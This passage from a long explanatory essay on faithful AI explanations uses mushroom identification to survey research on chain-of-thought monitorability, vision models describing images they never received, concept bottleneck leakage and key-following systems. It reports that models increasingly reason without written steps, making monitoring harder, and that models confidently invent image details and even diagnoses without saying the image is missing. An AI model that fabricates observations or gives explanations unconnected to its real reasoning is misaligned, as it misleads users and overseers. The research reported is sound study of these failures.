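METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sets a more practical standard in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It asks whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor models, and its experiments suggest that the reasoning might. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses when a task requires planning or remembering intermediate results. People's rough notes may also leave out much of their thinking, but people have to write down a calculation that is too long to do in their heads.

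This suggests that written reasoning should be more faithful when the model needs it. Du and colleagues cite METR and Emmons and colleagues (2025) for this observation. A forum comment on Chen and colleagues' paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, applies it to hint tests. A model can use an obvious hint in a single pass through its network, without writing anything. The commenter expects reasoning to be more revealing on hard problems, where each step depends on the last and the model has to write the steps down. On this view, the low rates in hint tests are real, but they reflect an influence that is particularly easy to leave out of the written reasoning.

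### Names that need no written steps

Recognising a mushroom may be another task that does not require written reasoning. An image classifier identifies a species in a single pass, and a vision-language model may be able to do the same with species it has often seen in training. If so, its written reasons are less likely to have determined its answer than the written steps of a long calculation are. They could describe the mushroom accurately even if the model would have named the same species without them.

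This is an inference, since the experiments described so far used exam questions, puzzles, maths problems and stories. One of Du and colleagues' results supports it. Nearly every solution to the hardest maths problems contained at least one consequential step, but fewer solutions to easier problems did. By the same reasoning, the text may matter more when an assistant has to compare an unfamiliar mushroom with several look-alikes than when it identifies a common one.

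Models are also getting better at working without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes this to better pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data) and some changes in the networks' design. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes AISI's finding that some models can now solve fairly difficult problems without writing out their working.

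### Descriptions of pictures that were never attached

A model can also give reasons that cite a photograph it never received. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) collected questions about images in 20 categories and sent only the text to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time without indicating that the image was missing. When the researchers added instructions that are common in tests of such models, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

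Some of the descriptions included diagnoses. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that they hadn't attached, such as a chest X-ray and a photograph of skin, and repeated each request 200 times. The model often answered that the image was normal or gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease much more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose upload had failed could receive such an answer and never find out that the model hadn't received the image.

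The models also did surprisingly well on tests without the images. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard sets of questions about images and videos, with and without the pictures. Without the pictures, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy.

This ratio includes lucky guesses. A model that gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right with images would keep 62.5% of that accuracy without them by tossing a coin. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 did better when it answered as if it had an image than when the researchers told it there was none and asked it to guess.

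The questions themselves contained clues to the answers. To show how much these could help a model, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same set, it did better than much larger models that received the images and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from those written for real X-rays. So a correct answer with a convincing description of the image does not show that the model used the image, or even that it received one.

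A model that invents an X-ray when it receives none may still read a real one correctly. Asadi and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing a system's answers with and without the image. If the answers hardly change, the system isn't basing them on the image. In an extreme case, LLaVA-RAD hardly ever changed its answer when Sadanandan and Behzadan removed the X-ray.

The forager could try a simple version of this test by sending the same question in a new conversation without the photograph. If the assistant again describes pink gills and a bare stem, its earlier description is poor evidence that it detected those features in the photograph.

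### Whether visual steps are true, and whether they matter

When a model does have the picture, most of what it writes about it may be true. Uppaal and colleagues divided the reasoning of several small vision-language models into perception steps, such as "the gills are pink", and steps of inference, such as "so this is not a death cap". Claude 4 Sonnet then checked each perception step against the image. The researchers reported the share that was wrong:

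unfaithful perception rate = false perception steps / all perception steps

On the MMVP question set, 8.4% of the perception steps written by the model ThinkLite-VL were false. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, about half of all reasoning chains with eight perception steps would contain at least one. The final answer was a poor guide to whether a chain contained a false step, because some chains with false steps ended in the right answer and some without any ended in a wrong one.

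Uppaal and colleagues reduced the error rate by having a second model flag false steps, which ThinkLite-VL then had to rewrite before continuing. The results depended on which model checked the steps.

| Model that checked the steps | False perception steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

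Two of the checkers removed most of the false steps, but accuracy rose with one and fell with the other, so truer descriptions evidently don't guarantee better answers. ThinkLite-VL was also poor at judging its own descriptions.

The percentages depend on Claude 4 Sonnet's ratings, which correlated reasonably well with those of two people on 300 examples (0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But the model may have rated text too highly when a related model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had already approved it.

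The study measured grounding, so it doesn't show whether the perception steps influenced the answers. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested for that influence in two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, that can zoom in on part of a picture while they reason. The enlarged crop becomes part of the chain of thought. The researchers either replaced it with a crop from the wrong part of the picture or kept it and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text. The questions came from V* Bench and HR-Bench, which ask about small details in large images.

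| Model | Questions | Change in accuracy after mistakes in the text (percentage points) | Change after a wrong crop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |

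Every change in the text column is statistically significant, but none in the crop column is. In these tests, replacing a close-up of the gills with one of something else would have led to nearly the same results. Yet if an assistant like these showed the gills beside its answer, a forager would naturally take the close-up as the evidence for the name.

The test shows that the models' answers hardly depended on the part of the image they displayed. It doesn't show that they ignored the image, because they still had the whole image and may have read the detail from it. The text had more influence, but even deliberate mistakes in it lowered accuracy by no more than about 13 points, so most correct answers probably stayed correct.

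Many of the crops were poor evidence. GPT-4o answered 59% of the V* Bench questions correctly when given only DeepEyes' crops, and 41% when given only Pixel-Reasoner's. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which rewarded them for including crops whether or not the crops showed relevant content.

They trained another model, rewarding it for crops that contained enough to answer the question and little else. GPT-4o could now answer 76% of the V* Bench questions from the crops. A wrong crop lowered the new model's accuracy on these questions by 3.66 points, a small but statistically significant effect. Mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.80 points, so even this model relied much more on the text it wrote than on the crops.

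## Can a classifier be forced to decide through named features?

One way to make stated features matter is to choose the name from them alone, which a concept bottleneck model tries to do in two stages. First, a network turns the photograph into scores for a fixed list of named features, called concepts, such as "pink gills" and "ring on the stem". Then a second, usually simpler classifier works out the name using only those scores. The list of scores is called the bottleneck because everything the second stage receives about the photograph passes through it.

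The idea of making a classifier decide through named features is older than today's image classifiers, which became more accurate than the early versions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a simple way to convert an ordinary neural network. They resized one layer to have one unit per feature and trained each unit to predict its feature.

### From photograph to scores to name

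A concept bottleneck model is a composition of two functions:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

Here x is the photograph, g is the feature predictor, ĉ is the list of feature scores, f is the class predictor and ŷ is the name.

Training requires photographs that people have labelled with features as well as names. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In independent training, f learns from the human feature labels and receives g's predictions only when the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising a combined error:

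total error = error in the name + λ × error in the features

A small λ lets the network sacrifice accurate features for more accurate names.

A user can correct g's scores between the two stages. Suppose g gives "pink gills" a score of 0.9 and f outputs "paddy straw mushroom". The forager turns the mushroom over, finds white gills and changes the score to 0. When f runs again, its output may change to "death cap". This also tests how much the score affected the output, without the need for a convincingly edited photograph.

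Koh and colleagues built models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays and to identify birds. The bird images came from CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no features such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 80.1% for a jointly trained bottleneck model and 76.0% for an independently trained one. All the bottleneck models predicted about 97% of the feature labels correctly. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network.

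The bottleneck also made the models less dependent on backgrounds. The researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network classified 37% of the birds correctly, compared with 50% to 52% for the bottleneck models. A feature such as a black wing occurs in many species, so it had appeared against many backgrounds during training.

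To test corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted features with the true ones. On the X-rays, correcting two features reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of features. They call the bird results optimistic, because the simulated expert never misread a feature and every bird of a species had the same features.

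Real users make mistakes and may not bother to correct anything. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 people in total, one on fraudulent emails and one on two species of sparrow. Each model used only six features, to avoid overloading the participants.

In the email study, people were right 76% of the time when working alone, 81% when they saw the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its features, whether or not they could change them. The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. But when the model's answer was wrong, people who saw the features without being able to change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottleneck models help when the task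 seems difficult, the features are easy to recognise and people actively use the corrections.

### A weighted sum instead of a path

Like a taxonomic key, a bottleneck model uses features with names, and anyone can inspect the rule that leads from them to the answer. The rule itself is usually different. In the bird models of Koh and colleagues, f gives each species a weighted sum of the feature scores, and the species with the highest total wins:

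total = b + w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + … + w₁₁₂ĉ₁₁₂

The weights w show how strongly each feature counts for or against the species, and b is a starting value.

To see how this differs from a path, suppose a model separates the two mushrooms by scoring three features, with weights made up for this example. Pink spores add 3 points, and a bare stem and a dark sac add 2 each. White spores subtract 3 points, and a ring and a white sac subtract 2 each. A positive total means "paddy straw mushroom", and a negative one means "death cap".

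A death cap that has lost its ring and has a sac darkened by soil scores −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, so the model calls it a straw mushroom. A key that starts with spore colour would have ruled out that name at the first couplet. But if the death cap still has its ring and white sac, and the model misreads only the spores as pink, the total is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and the model names it correctly. With the key, the same mistake would have sent the user down the wrong branch.

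A weighted sum therefore behaves more like a multi-access key that tolerates some mismatches. It can still classify a bird correctly despite a mistake, but no single feature is decisive unless its weight exceeds the others combined. It is also harder to follow because it uses all 112 answers for each bird, while the shortest possible key to 200 species needs about eight.

### How the class leaks through the scores

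The feature names explain the decision only if the scores mean what the names suggest. Leakage occurs when the scores carry information about the class beyond what the features mean.

Suppose a model has only one feature, "sac at the base", and receives equal numbers of death caps and straw mushrooms. Both species have a sac, so the feature can't separate them. But a jointly trained network might give every death cap a score of 0.95 and every straw mushroom a score of 0.80. Both scores correctly indicate a sac, and f can classify every mushroom correctly by answering "death cap" whenever the score exceeds 0.9. The explanation would be "sac present" for every mushroom.

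Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as the uncertainty about the name that the scores remove beyond what the true features remove:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is uncertainty in bits, y is the name, c is the true yes-or-no feature and ĉ is its score. In the example, knowing that there is a sac leaves one bit of uncertainty about the name, the same as a coin toss. Knowing the score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

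Leakage can make corrections misleading. If a model gives a straw mushroom a sac score of 0.80, a forager who can plainly see the sac might raise the score to 1. This would change the answer to "death cap", although the forager had only confirmed the model's finding. Koh and colleagues found a related failure in an X-ray model they trained jointly with a very small λ. Replacing its predicted features with the true ones made its grades slightly worse.

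*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards a score for containing information about its feature but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. The paper demonstrates this with Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes that each contain one of four shapes. The chosen features, such as the object's colour, revealed almost nothing about its shape, yet the standard bottleneck model predicted every feature and every shape correctly. Models with stricter bottlenecks got the shape right only about 30% of the time, not much better than guessing.

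### Stricter, richer and tree-shaped bottlenecks

The most direct remedy is to round each score to yes or no before f receives it. In the sac example, 0.95 and 0.80 both become "yes", so f can no longer use the difference between them to decide. Researchers call this design a hard bottleneck, while a soft bottleneck passes the unrounded scores to f.

Almudévar and colleagues kept the decimal scores but added a training penalty for any score that differs from the value the true feature alone would predict. The penalty would push a network to give all mushrooms with a sac the same score. The developer chooses the strength of the penalty, and a stronger one removes more of the extra information.

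Other variants let more information through to improve accuracy. A concept embedding model represents each feature by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The user sees one score for "pink gills", but the class predictor receives the whole list. If the user corrects that score, the model switches to the list for the opposite answer. Hybrid models instead add unnamed numbers to the bottleneck, as a side channel for information the named features miss.

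Ragkousis and Parbhoo's variant looks most like an identification key. They replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree trained on the human yes-or-no labels, so each path is a series of questions about features. When a path ends in a group of cases the tree can't separate, the method tries to split the group using the decimal values of the features already on that path. It keeps the usual minimum group size, so any new branch must depend on information in the decimal values.

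In the mushroom example, the tree would first check whether there is a sac, and both species have one. An added branch would then check whether the sac score exceeds 0.9. A reader can see at once that this second check isn't about a feature of the mushroom. The tree also shows which specimens the leakage affects, while a weighted sum mixes it into every total. Ragkousis and Parbhoo report that controlling leakage this way improves accuracy as well as the explanations.

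### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

None of these designs guarantees that a score for wing colour comes from the wing. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using the dataset that researchers most often use to test bottleneck models.

In the original data, one paid annotator per photograph marked the bird's features and rated how certain each answer was. To reduce noise in these labels, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave all its photographs the same labels. As a result, a bird whose legs are hidden still has a label for leg colour, and males and females of a species share one description even when their plumage differs.

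The species-level labels match the annotators' answers for individual photographs about 82% of the time, or 84% when only the annotators' surest answers are counted. A network that detected only visible features should therefore match the species-level labels about 82% of the time, but standard models match them about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that such models must partly recognise the species and then predict its typical features, whereas a bottleneck model is supposed to predict the features first.

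Rounding the scores doesn't solve this problem, because a network that has recognised a species can fill in that species' list of yes-or-no features, and f can look up the matching name.

Saralajew and colleagues next gave classifiers the annotators' answers for each photograph, but not the photograph itself. The best classifier, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds correctly. The bottleneck models they tested reached 73% and 77% with species-level labels.

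The extra accuracy may not all have come from leakage. A single annotator can make mistakes, and a yes-or-no answer discards detail that a network could legitimately use, such as the exact shade of a wing. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the middle of a rough reference band, not an upper limit.

The result is still fairly good for such noisy answers. If the answers to an eight-step key matched the species descriptions 82% of the time, and mismatches were independent, the user would reach the right name only about 20% of the time (0.82⁸). Considering many features at once makes better use of unreliable observations than following a single path.

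Saralajew and colleagues also trained a simple new classifier on each model's visible feature scores. If the original model had used only those scores, the new classifier should have been able to match it. For the concept embedding model, the new classifier was 69.7% accurate, compared with 76.9% for the original. The gap was wider with labels for individual photographs, at 52.2% against 67.5%. A classifier trained on the embeddings recovered almost all of the missing accuracy, so the information was in these lists of numbers, which users don't see.

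The researchers then used networks that compute each feature score from one small square patch of the photograph, and again measured how accurately a simple classifier could name the species from the scores. All the models in this comparison learned from species-level labels.

| Area available for each feature | Features predicted correctly | Species named correctly from the scores |
|---|---|---|
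| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The images were 224 pixels wide, and most of the information about the species had evidently come from outside a 33-pixel patch. Some of that information may have been legitimate, since a patch that small can't show a bird's shape or a pattern that extends over several parts. Changing the network may also have changed more than the area it could use, so Saralajew and colleagues don't claim to have measured exactly how much each cause contributed.

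Joint training increased the leakage even with small patches. When the 33-pixel model also learned to predict the species, the accuracy of predicting species from its scores rose from 43% to 55%, but its accuracy in identifying the bird's features fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

**Using the head in place of other parts**

Each score in the 33-pixel model came from one patch, so the researchers were able to check whether that patch lay close to the part the feature described.

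| Part described by the feature | Patch near that part, species-level labels | Patch near that part, labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model mostly predicted body, wing and tail features from the head. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, and every bird of a species had the same feature labels, so the head predicted them all. A user who looked at the wing and corrected its colour would be changing a number that depended on the head. Labels for each photograph reduced the problem, but the model still located tail and leg features poorly. This test covered only features that the model had correctly marked as present, not those it wrongly added.

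If a score for wing colour depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower the score. In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the feature's score by only 0.034 on average, about twice the effect of blurring a random area. But blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model had responded to the blurring in a way that a user watching that feature's score would hardly have noticed.

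The test recorded only the score of the feature whose part the researchers had blurred, so some of the changes in predicted species may have come from other scores. The 33-pixel model responded more strongly, and its scores (on a scale from −1 to 1) fell by 0.437 on average. The drop was much larger for head features (0.755) than for features of other parts (0.135), which fits the finding that the model used the head to score features of other parts. The two models used different networks and differently cropped images, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

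Saralajew and colleagues show that a bottleneck model can get both names and features right without reading the features from the right parts of the picture. They didn't test corrections. They also examined only one dataset, so their results don't show how much leakage a model for mushrooms or X-rays would have.

### The case for allowing some leakage

A feature list may leave out features the classifier needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles but has no feature for scales. The model must either get information about scales from outside its list or make avoidable mistakes. Complete lists are rare because features are expensive to label and nobody can foresee every one that will matter.

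Espinosa Zarlenga therefore distinguishes benign from harmful leakage. Leakage is benign if it adds information that the named features lack, while the information about each named feature stays in the part that a user's correction changes. In the mushroom example, an unnamed number could harmlessly carry information about the smell. But if it also carried the colour of the gills, correcting "pink gills" would leave the old colour in that number.

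To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty during training. The training program sets all the named features to their true values and penalises the model if it still misclassifies the input. The model then has to use the unnamed numbers alongside correct features, so it gains less from storing the same information twice.

An experiment on CUB used only 22 of the features. An independently trained bottleneck model with little leakage correctly identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed numbers, trained with the penalty, correctly identified 73.3% and predicted the features almost as well as the first model. Its accuracy rose when the researchers corrected its feature predictions. Some leaky models trained without a strong penalty hardly improved or got worse when the researchers made such corrections.

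Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.3 of the five with the low-leakage model. Two versions of the low-leakage model, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. This suggests that the hybrid model used the named features much as the low-leakage model did.

But the five largest weights don't show how much the other inputs contribute together. The hybrid model identified 26% more of the photographs correctly, and that gain required information beyond the 22 features. So for many birds, the named features can't be the whole reason for the answer, and a user can't check the unnamed numbers.

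Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that an incomplete list of features cannot fully explain any model's predictions. This is true if the explanation has to account for what makes the bird a member of its species. If it only has to account for the model's output, the listed features can completely explain even the wrong answers of a model without leakage, because they determined those answers. Someone who wants the most accurate name with some useful reasons has grounds to prefer the hybrid model, but someone who needs to audit each decision may prefer the less accurate model without leakage.

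Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be harmless. They ask developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the features. Espinosa Zarlenga also acknowledges that leakage may make corrections unreliable when conditions change and may let models learn accidental clues, though ordinary neural networks learn them too.

### Bottlenecks added to finished models

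Labelling every photograph with features is expensive, so many developers now start with a finished image network and add a bottleneck. They leave the network unchanged and train a small program to convert its internal numbers into feature scores. The examples of each feature come from another set of images or from a vision-language model that labels the photographs. The developers then train a new class predictor on the scores.

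With some of these designs, the feature names make almost no difference to accuracy. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that both added stages are often linear, meaning that they only multiply their inputs by weights and add them up. If z is the list of internal numbers, the calculation is

ŷ = W₂(W₁z) = (W₂W₁)z = Wz

The two stages amount to a single ordinary classifier. Tapli and colleagues replaced the features with random strings such as "yeoxs", and the model still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-category test. Terms from Roman law also worked. The researchers recommend adding a non-linear step between the network and the feature scores, so that the stages no longer merge into one.

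Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a classifier given enough scores computed from random weights came close to the accuracy of models with real feature names. Each random score mixes many of the network's internal numbers, and a large enough set of these mixtures contains nearly all the original information. The classifier can learn to extract that information even though the scores are meaningless.

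Schmalwasser and colleagues then devised a test that exposes false features. They used simple computer-drawn objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every true feature and the correct rule for naming an object from its features. They compared the class predictor the model had learned with one that always applied the correct rule.

| How the model learned its features | Correct names with the learned rule | Correct names with the correct rule |
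|---|---|---|
| True labels on the same kind of image | 100% | 100% |
| True labels on very different images | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| Automatic labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Automatic labels from Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

CLIP and Grounding DINO both match images with text. Guessing would have been right about 3% of the time, so the features from Grounding DINO were almost useless to a rule that took their names literally. This didn't show with the learned rule, because it had adapted to the mistakes. If a model consistently scores white gills as pink, for example, its class predictor can learn that "pink gills" means "death cap". The model will then name the species correctly but give a false explanation.

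Random errors did little harm because they tended to cancel out during training, but systematic errors, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water, taught the model the wrong feature. Grounding DINO may do better on ordinary photographs than on drawings of shapes. Still, the comparison shows why a correct class name is poor evidence that the features were identified correctly if the class predictor could learn to give them other meanings. A published key provides a fixed rule, because its couplets don't change when a user keeps misreading spore colour.

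### What it costs to come closer to a key

Several design choices make a bottleneck model work more like a key, and the measured loss of accuracy on CUB varies widely between them. The studies used different networks and feature lists, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Design choice | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train f on human feature labels, separately from g | 80.1% | 76.0% | Koh and colleagues |
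| Pass on yes-or-no features instead of decimals | 77.6% | 73.5% to 75.5% | Almudévar and colleagues |
| Strongly penalise other information in the scores | 77.6% | 73.5% | Almudévar and colleagues |
| Allow no unnamed numbers, with only 22 features | 73.3% | 47.6% | Espinosa Zarlenga |
| Compute each feature from a 33-pixel patch | 72% | 43% | Saralajew and colleagues |
| Also train on labels for each photograph | 43% | 25% | Saralajew and colleagues |

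Limiting a classifier to yes-or-no features seems to lower its accuracy by only two to four percentage points. The loss may be this small partly because such features leave open the most important route for leakage. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores from their model that could use the whole image, a classifier still identified about 73% of the birds correctly from the rounded scores. The model had learned from species-level labels, so it could pass on the species through an ordinary list of features.

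The choices that lower accuracy are those that force the scores to depend on visible evidence or that remove information the feature list doesn't cover. Part of the loss comes from the data, so better annotations and longer feature lists could make a strict model more accurate. Saralajew and colleagues suggest this for CUB, where each photograph's labels come from one person.

A decision tree over yes-or-no features would give the user a path to follow, but a wrong answer along it could lead to the wrong species. A careful person using a key can leave a couplet unanswered, whereas a standard bottleneck model scores every feature, and species-level labels train it to do so even for parts that the photograph doesn't show. Given the forager's picture, taken from above, it would still score the colour of the gills. To match a careful user, the model would need a third answer, "not visible", and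 a class predictor that could return several possible names when it received that answer.

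## Can a language model work through a key?

A vision-language model can answer "not visible" if its only task is to answer questions about the specimen. An ordinary computer program stores the key, chooses the next question, and sends it to the model with the photographs and a list of permitted answers. The program then records the reply and follows the matching lead, so the model never chooses a name.

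This split between model and program comes from *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by Qing Lyu and others, some of whom also wrote the 2024 survey of explanation methods. In their approach, a language model translates a question from everyday language into a form that a symbolic solver can process, and the solver, a conventional program, works out the answer. In identification, the model would translate photographs into character states, and the key would take the place of the solver:

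aᵢ = M(photographs, qᵢ)

possible names = K(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Here M is the model, qᵢ is a question, aᵢ is the model's answer and K is the program that applies the key. The structure resembles a concept bottleneck model, but it uses a fixed rule. Each answer is also a word from a short list instead of a decimal score, which leaves less room for leakage.

### A record for the forager's mushroom

Suppose the forager digs up the mushroom, photographs it from above, the side and below, and again writes, "I think this is a straw mushroom." The program doesn't pass the message to the model. It follows the four-couplet key to the death cap, *Amanita ocreata*, the paddy straw mushroom and *Pluteus*, prompting the model about one character at a time.

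| Question | Model's answer | Evidence | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the spore print? | Not visible | No photograph shows a print | Couplet 1: keeps both branches |
| Is there a sac around the base of the stem? | Yes | Photo 2, base of the stem | Leads 2a and 4a: rules out *Pluteus* and white-spored mushrooms without a sac |
| Is there a ring on the stem? | No | Photo 2, upper stem | Lead 4a: keeps the straw mushroom. Lead 2a: keeps the *Amanita* branch, since the ring is only "usually" there |
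| What colour is the cap? | Brownish | Photo 1 | Lead 3a: keeps the death cap, rules out *A. ocreata* |
| **Result** | Death cap or paddy straw mushroom | | Asks for a spore print |

The forager leaves the cap on a sheet of paper overnight and sends a fourth photograph. The program repeats its first question, the model answers "white", and only the death cap remains, although this one had lost its ring.

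The third photograph already showed the gills, but a model that inferred a white spore print from white-looking gills would have been guessing. The program should also report when no lead matches, instead of choosing the nearest name. For example, if the answers were pink spores, a sac and a ring, neither lead of couplet 4 would match.

### What is faithful by construction

The program's design guarantees that the path from the answers to the name is faithful. The program receives no information about the mushroom except the answers, so they alone determine the name.

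The answers themselves have no such guarantee. The model receives whole photographs with every question, so it may settle on "straw mushroom" before it answers any of the questions. It could then report that there is no ring because straw mushrooms don't have one, whatever the upper stem looks like. Such an answer is back-filled from a name the model had already guessed. The record doesn't show whether an answer was back-filled, even with the evidence column, because a model can name the right part of a photograph without having used it.

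Back-filling also makes a record look stronger than it is. Four answers that all come from one guess provide no more support than the guess did, even though they look like four observations. The program will apply the key to them correctly and return the name that the model started with.

Ordinary misreadings are easier to deal with than back-filled answers. They compound along a path through the key, but a developer could replace the couplets with a multi-access table that tolerates a mismatch or two. The table wouldn't help with back-filled answers, because they all match the same wrong species.

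### When the model applies the rule itself

A simpler system would give the whole job to the language model and ask it to explain its answer. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) show in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* that this can go badly wrong. They trained five language models to imitate a randomly generated decision tree with seven levels. Each level compared a number from the input with a threshold, and the tree's final output was the class 0 or 1. The models never received the tree and had to learn it from 2,000 example inputs. The researchers then asked separately for the answer and for an explanation, which had to list every comparison and finish with the class.

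| | Answers correct | Explanations ending in the correct class | Answer and explanation agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared record | 45% to 52% | 98% to 100% | 44% to 51% |
| Shared record written first | 72% to 88% | 72% to 88% | 99.5% to 100% |

In the first row, the explanations nearly always led to the right class, while the answers were no better than chance. A reader who checked an explanation against the tree would usually have found no error, although the model had not produced its answer that way.

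In the second row, the model first wrote a compact record of its decision at each level. It then produced the answer and the explanation from that record, without using either to write the other. The explanations became less accurate but more faithful, because they contained the same mistakes as the answers.

Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped entries in the records of one model, Llama 3 8B, to test whether the record determined the output. Almost all the changes carried through to both the answer and the explanation. However, they also flipped the final class, which was the last entry in the record, so the model may have copied its answer from there without using the earlier steps. A program that calculates the class from the steps removes this doubt.

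A few lines of code can follow a key without any errors, whereas Llama 3 8B's recorded decisions were right 99.5% of the time at the first level but only 74.5% at the seventh. A stronger model with the key in its instructions would probably do much better than a small one that had to learn the tree from examples. The inputs in this experiment were numbers, but with photographs the model also has to find the character and decide which state it shows.

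### Keys written by language models

Language models can also help to write the rules. Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, built decision trees for tables of data without using any of the data. To predict diabetes, for example, the language model might propose splitting patients at a glucose level of 140 and estimate the chance of diabetes on each side. A program then calculates how mixed each branch is:

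Gini impurity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂²)

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of the two classes. The value is 0 if everyone in the branch belongs to one class and 0.5 if the classes are equally common. If the model estimates that 85% of patients above 140 have diabetes, that branch scores 1 − (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.255. The program picks the split with the lowest combined impurity and repeats the process within each branch. This is close to how Gower and Payne chose characters, except that their proportions came from a table of real species. The language model's estimates were at first so overconfident that the tree often stopped growing after a single node, and the researchers had to tell the model to be more cautious.

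Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, found that language models are better at writing single rules than whole paths through a tree. In their method, the model writes rules such as "age at least 20", and a program uses a few labelled examples to arrange them into a tree. The model then reviews the label at the end of each path and can change it. The finished tree classifies new cases without a language model. For a mushroom key, this suggests asking a model to propose characters and having a program like Pankhurst's order them.

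*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) has a language model describe each feature in words and also write code to compute it. One such feature is the percentage of the first 20 letters that are G or C. The decision tree uses the computed value, so both the features and the path through the tree are faithful by construction. Nobody can write a similarly short formula for "sac at the base" in a photograph, so a mushroom key still needs a model or a person to make the observations.

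A tree can be perfectly faithful and still contain false rules. A language model that is wrong about which mushrooms have rings will write a bad key, so a mycologist would have to check the key. *Assessing ChatGPT for taxonomic and floristic studies* tested ChatGPT on botanical tasks, including writing taxonomic keys. Following an existing key is a different task. Several searches found no evaluation of a vision-language model working through a published key, so the evidence about this design comes from tests of its parts.

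### How well models read characters

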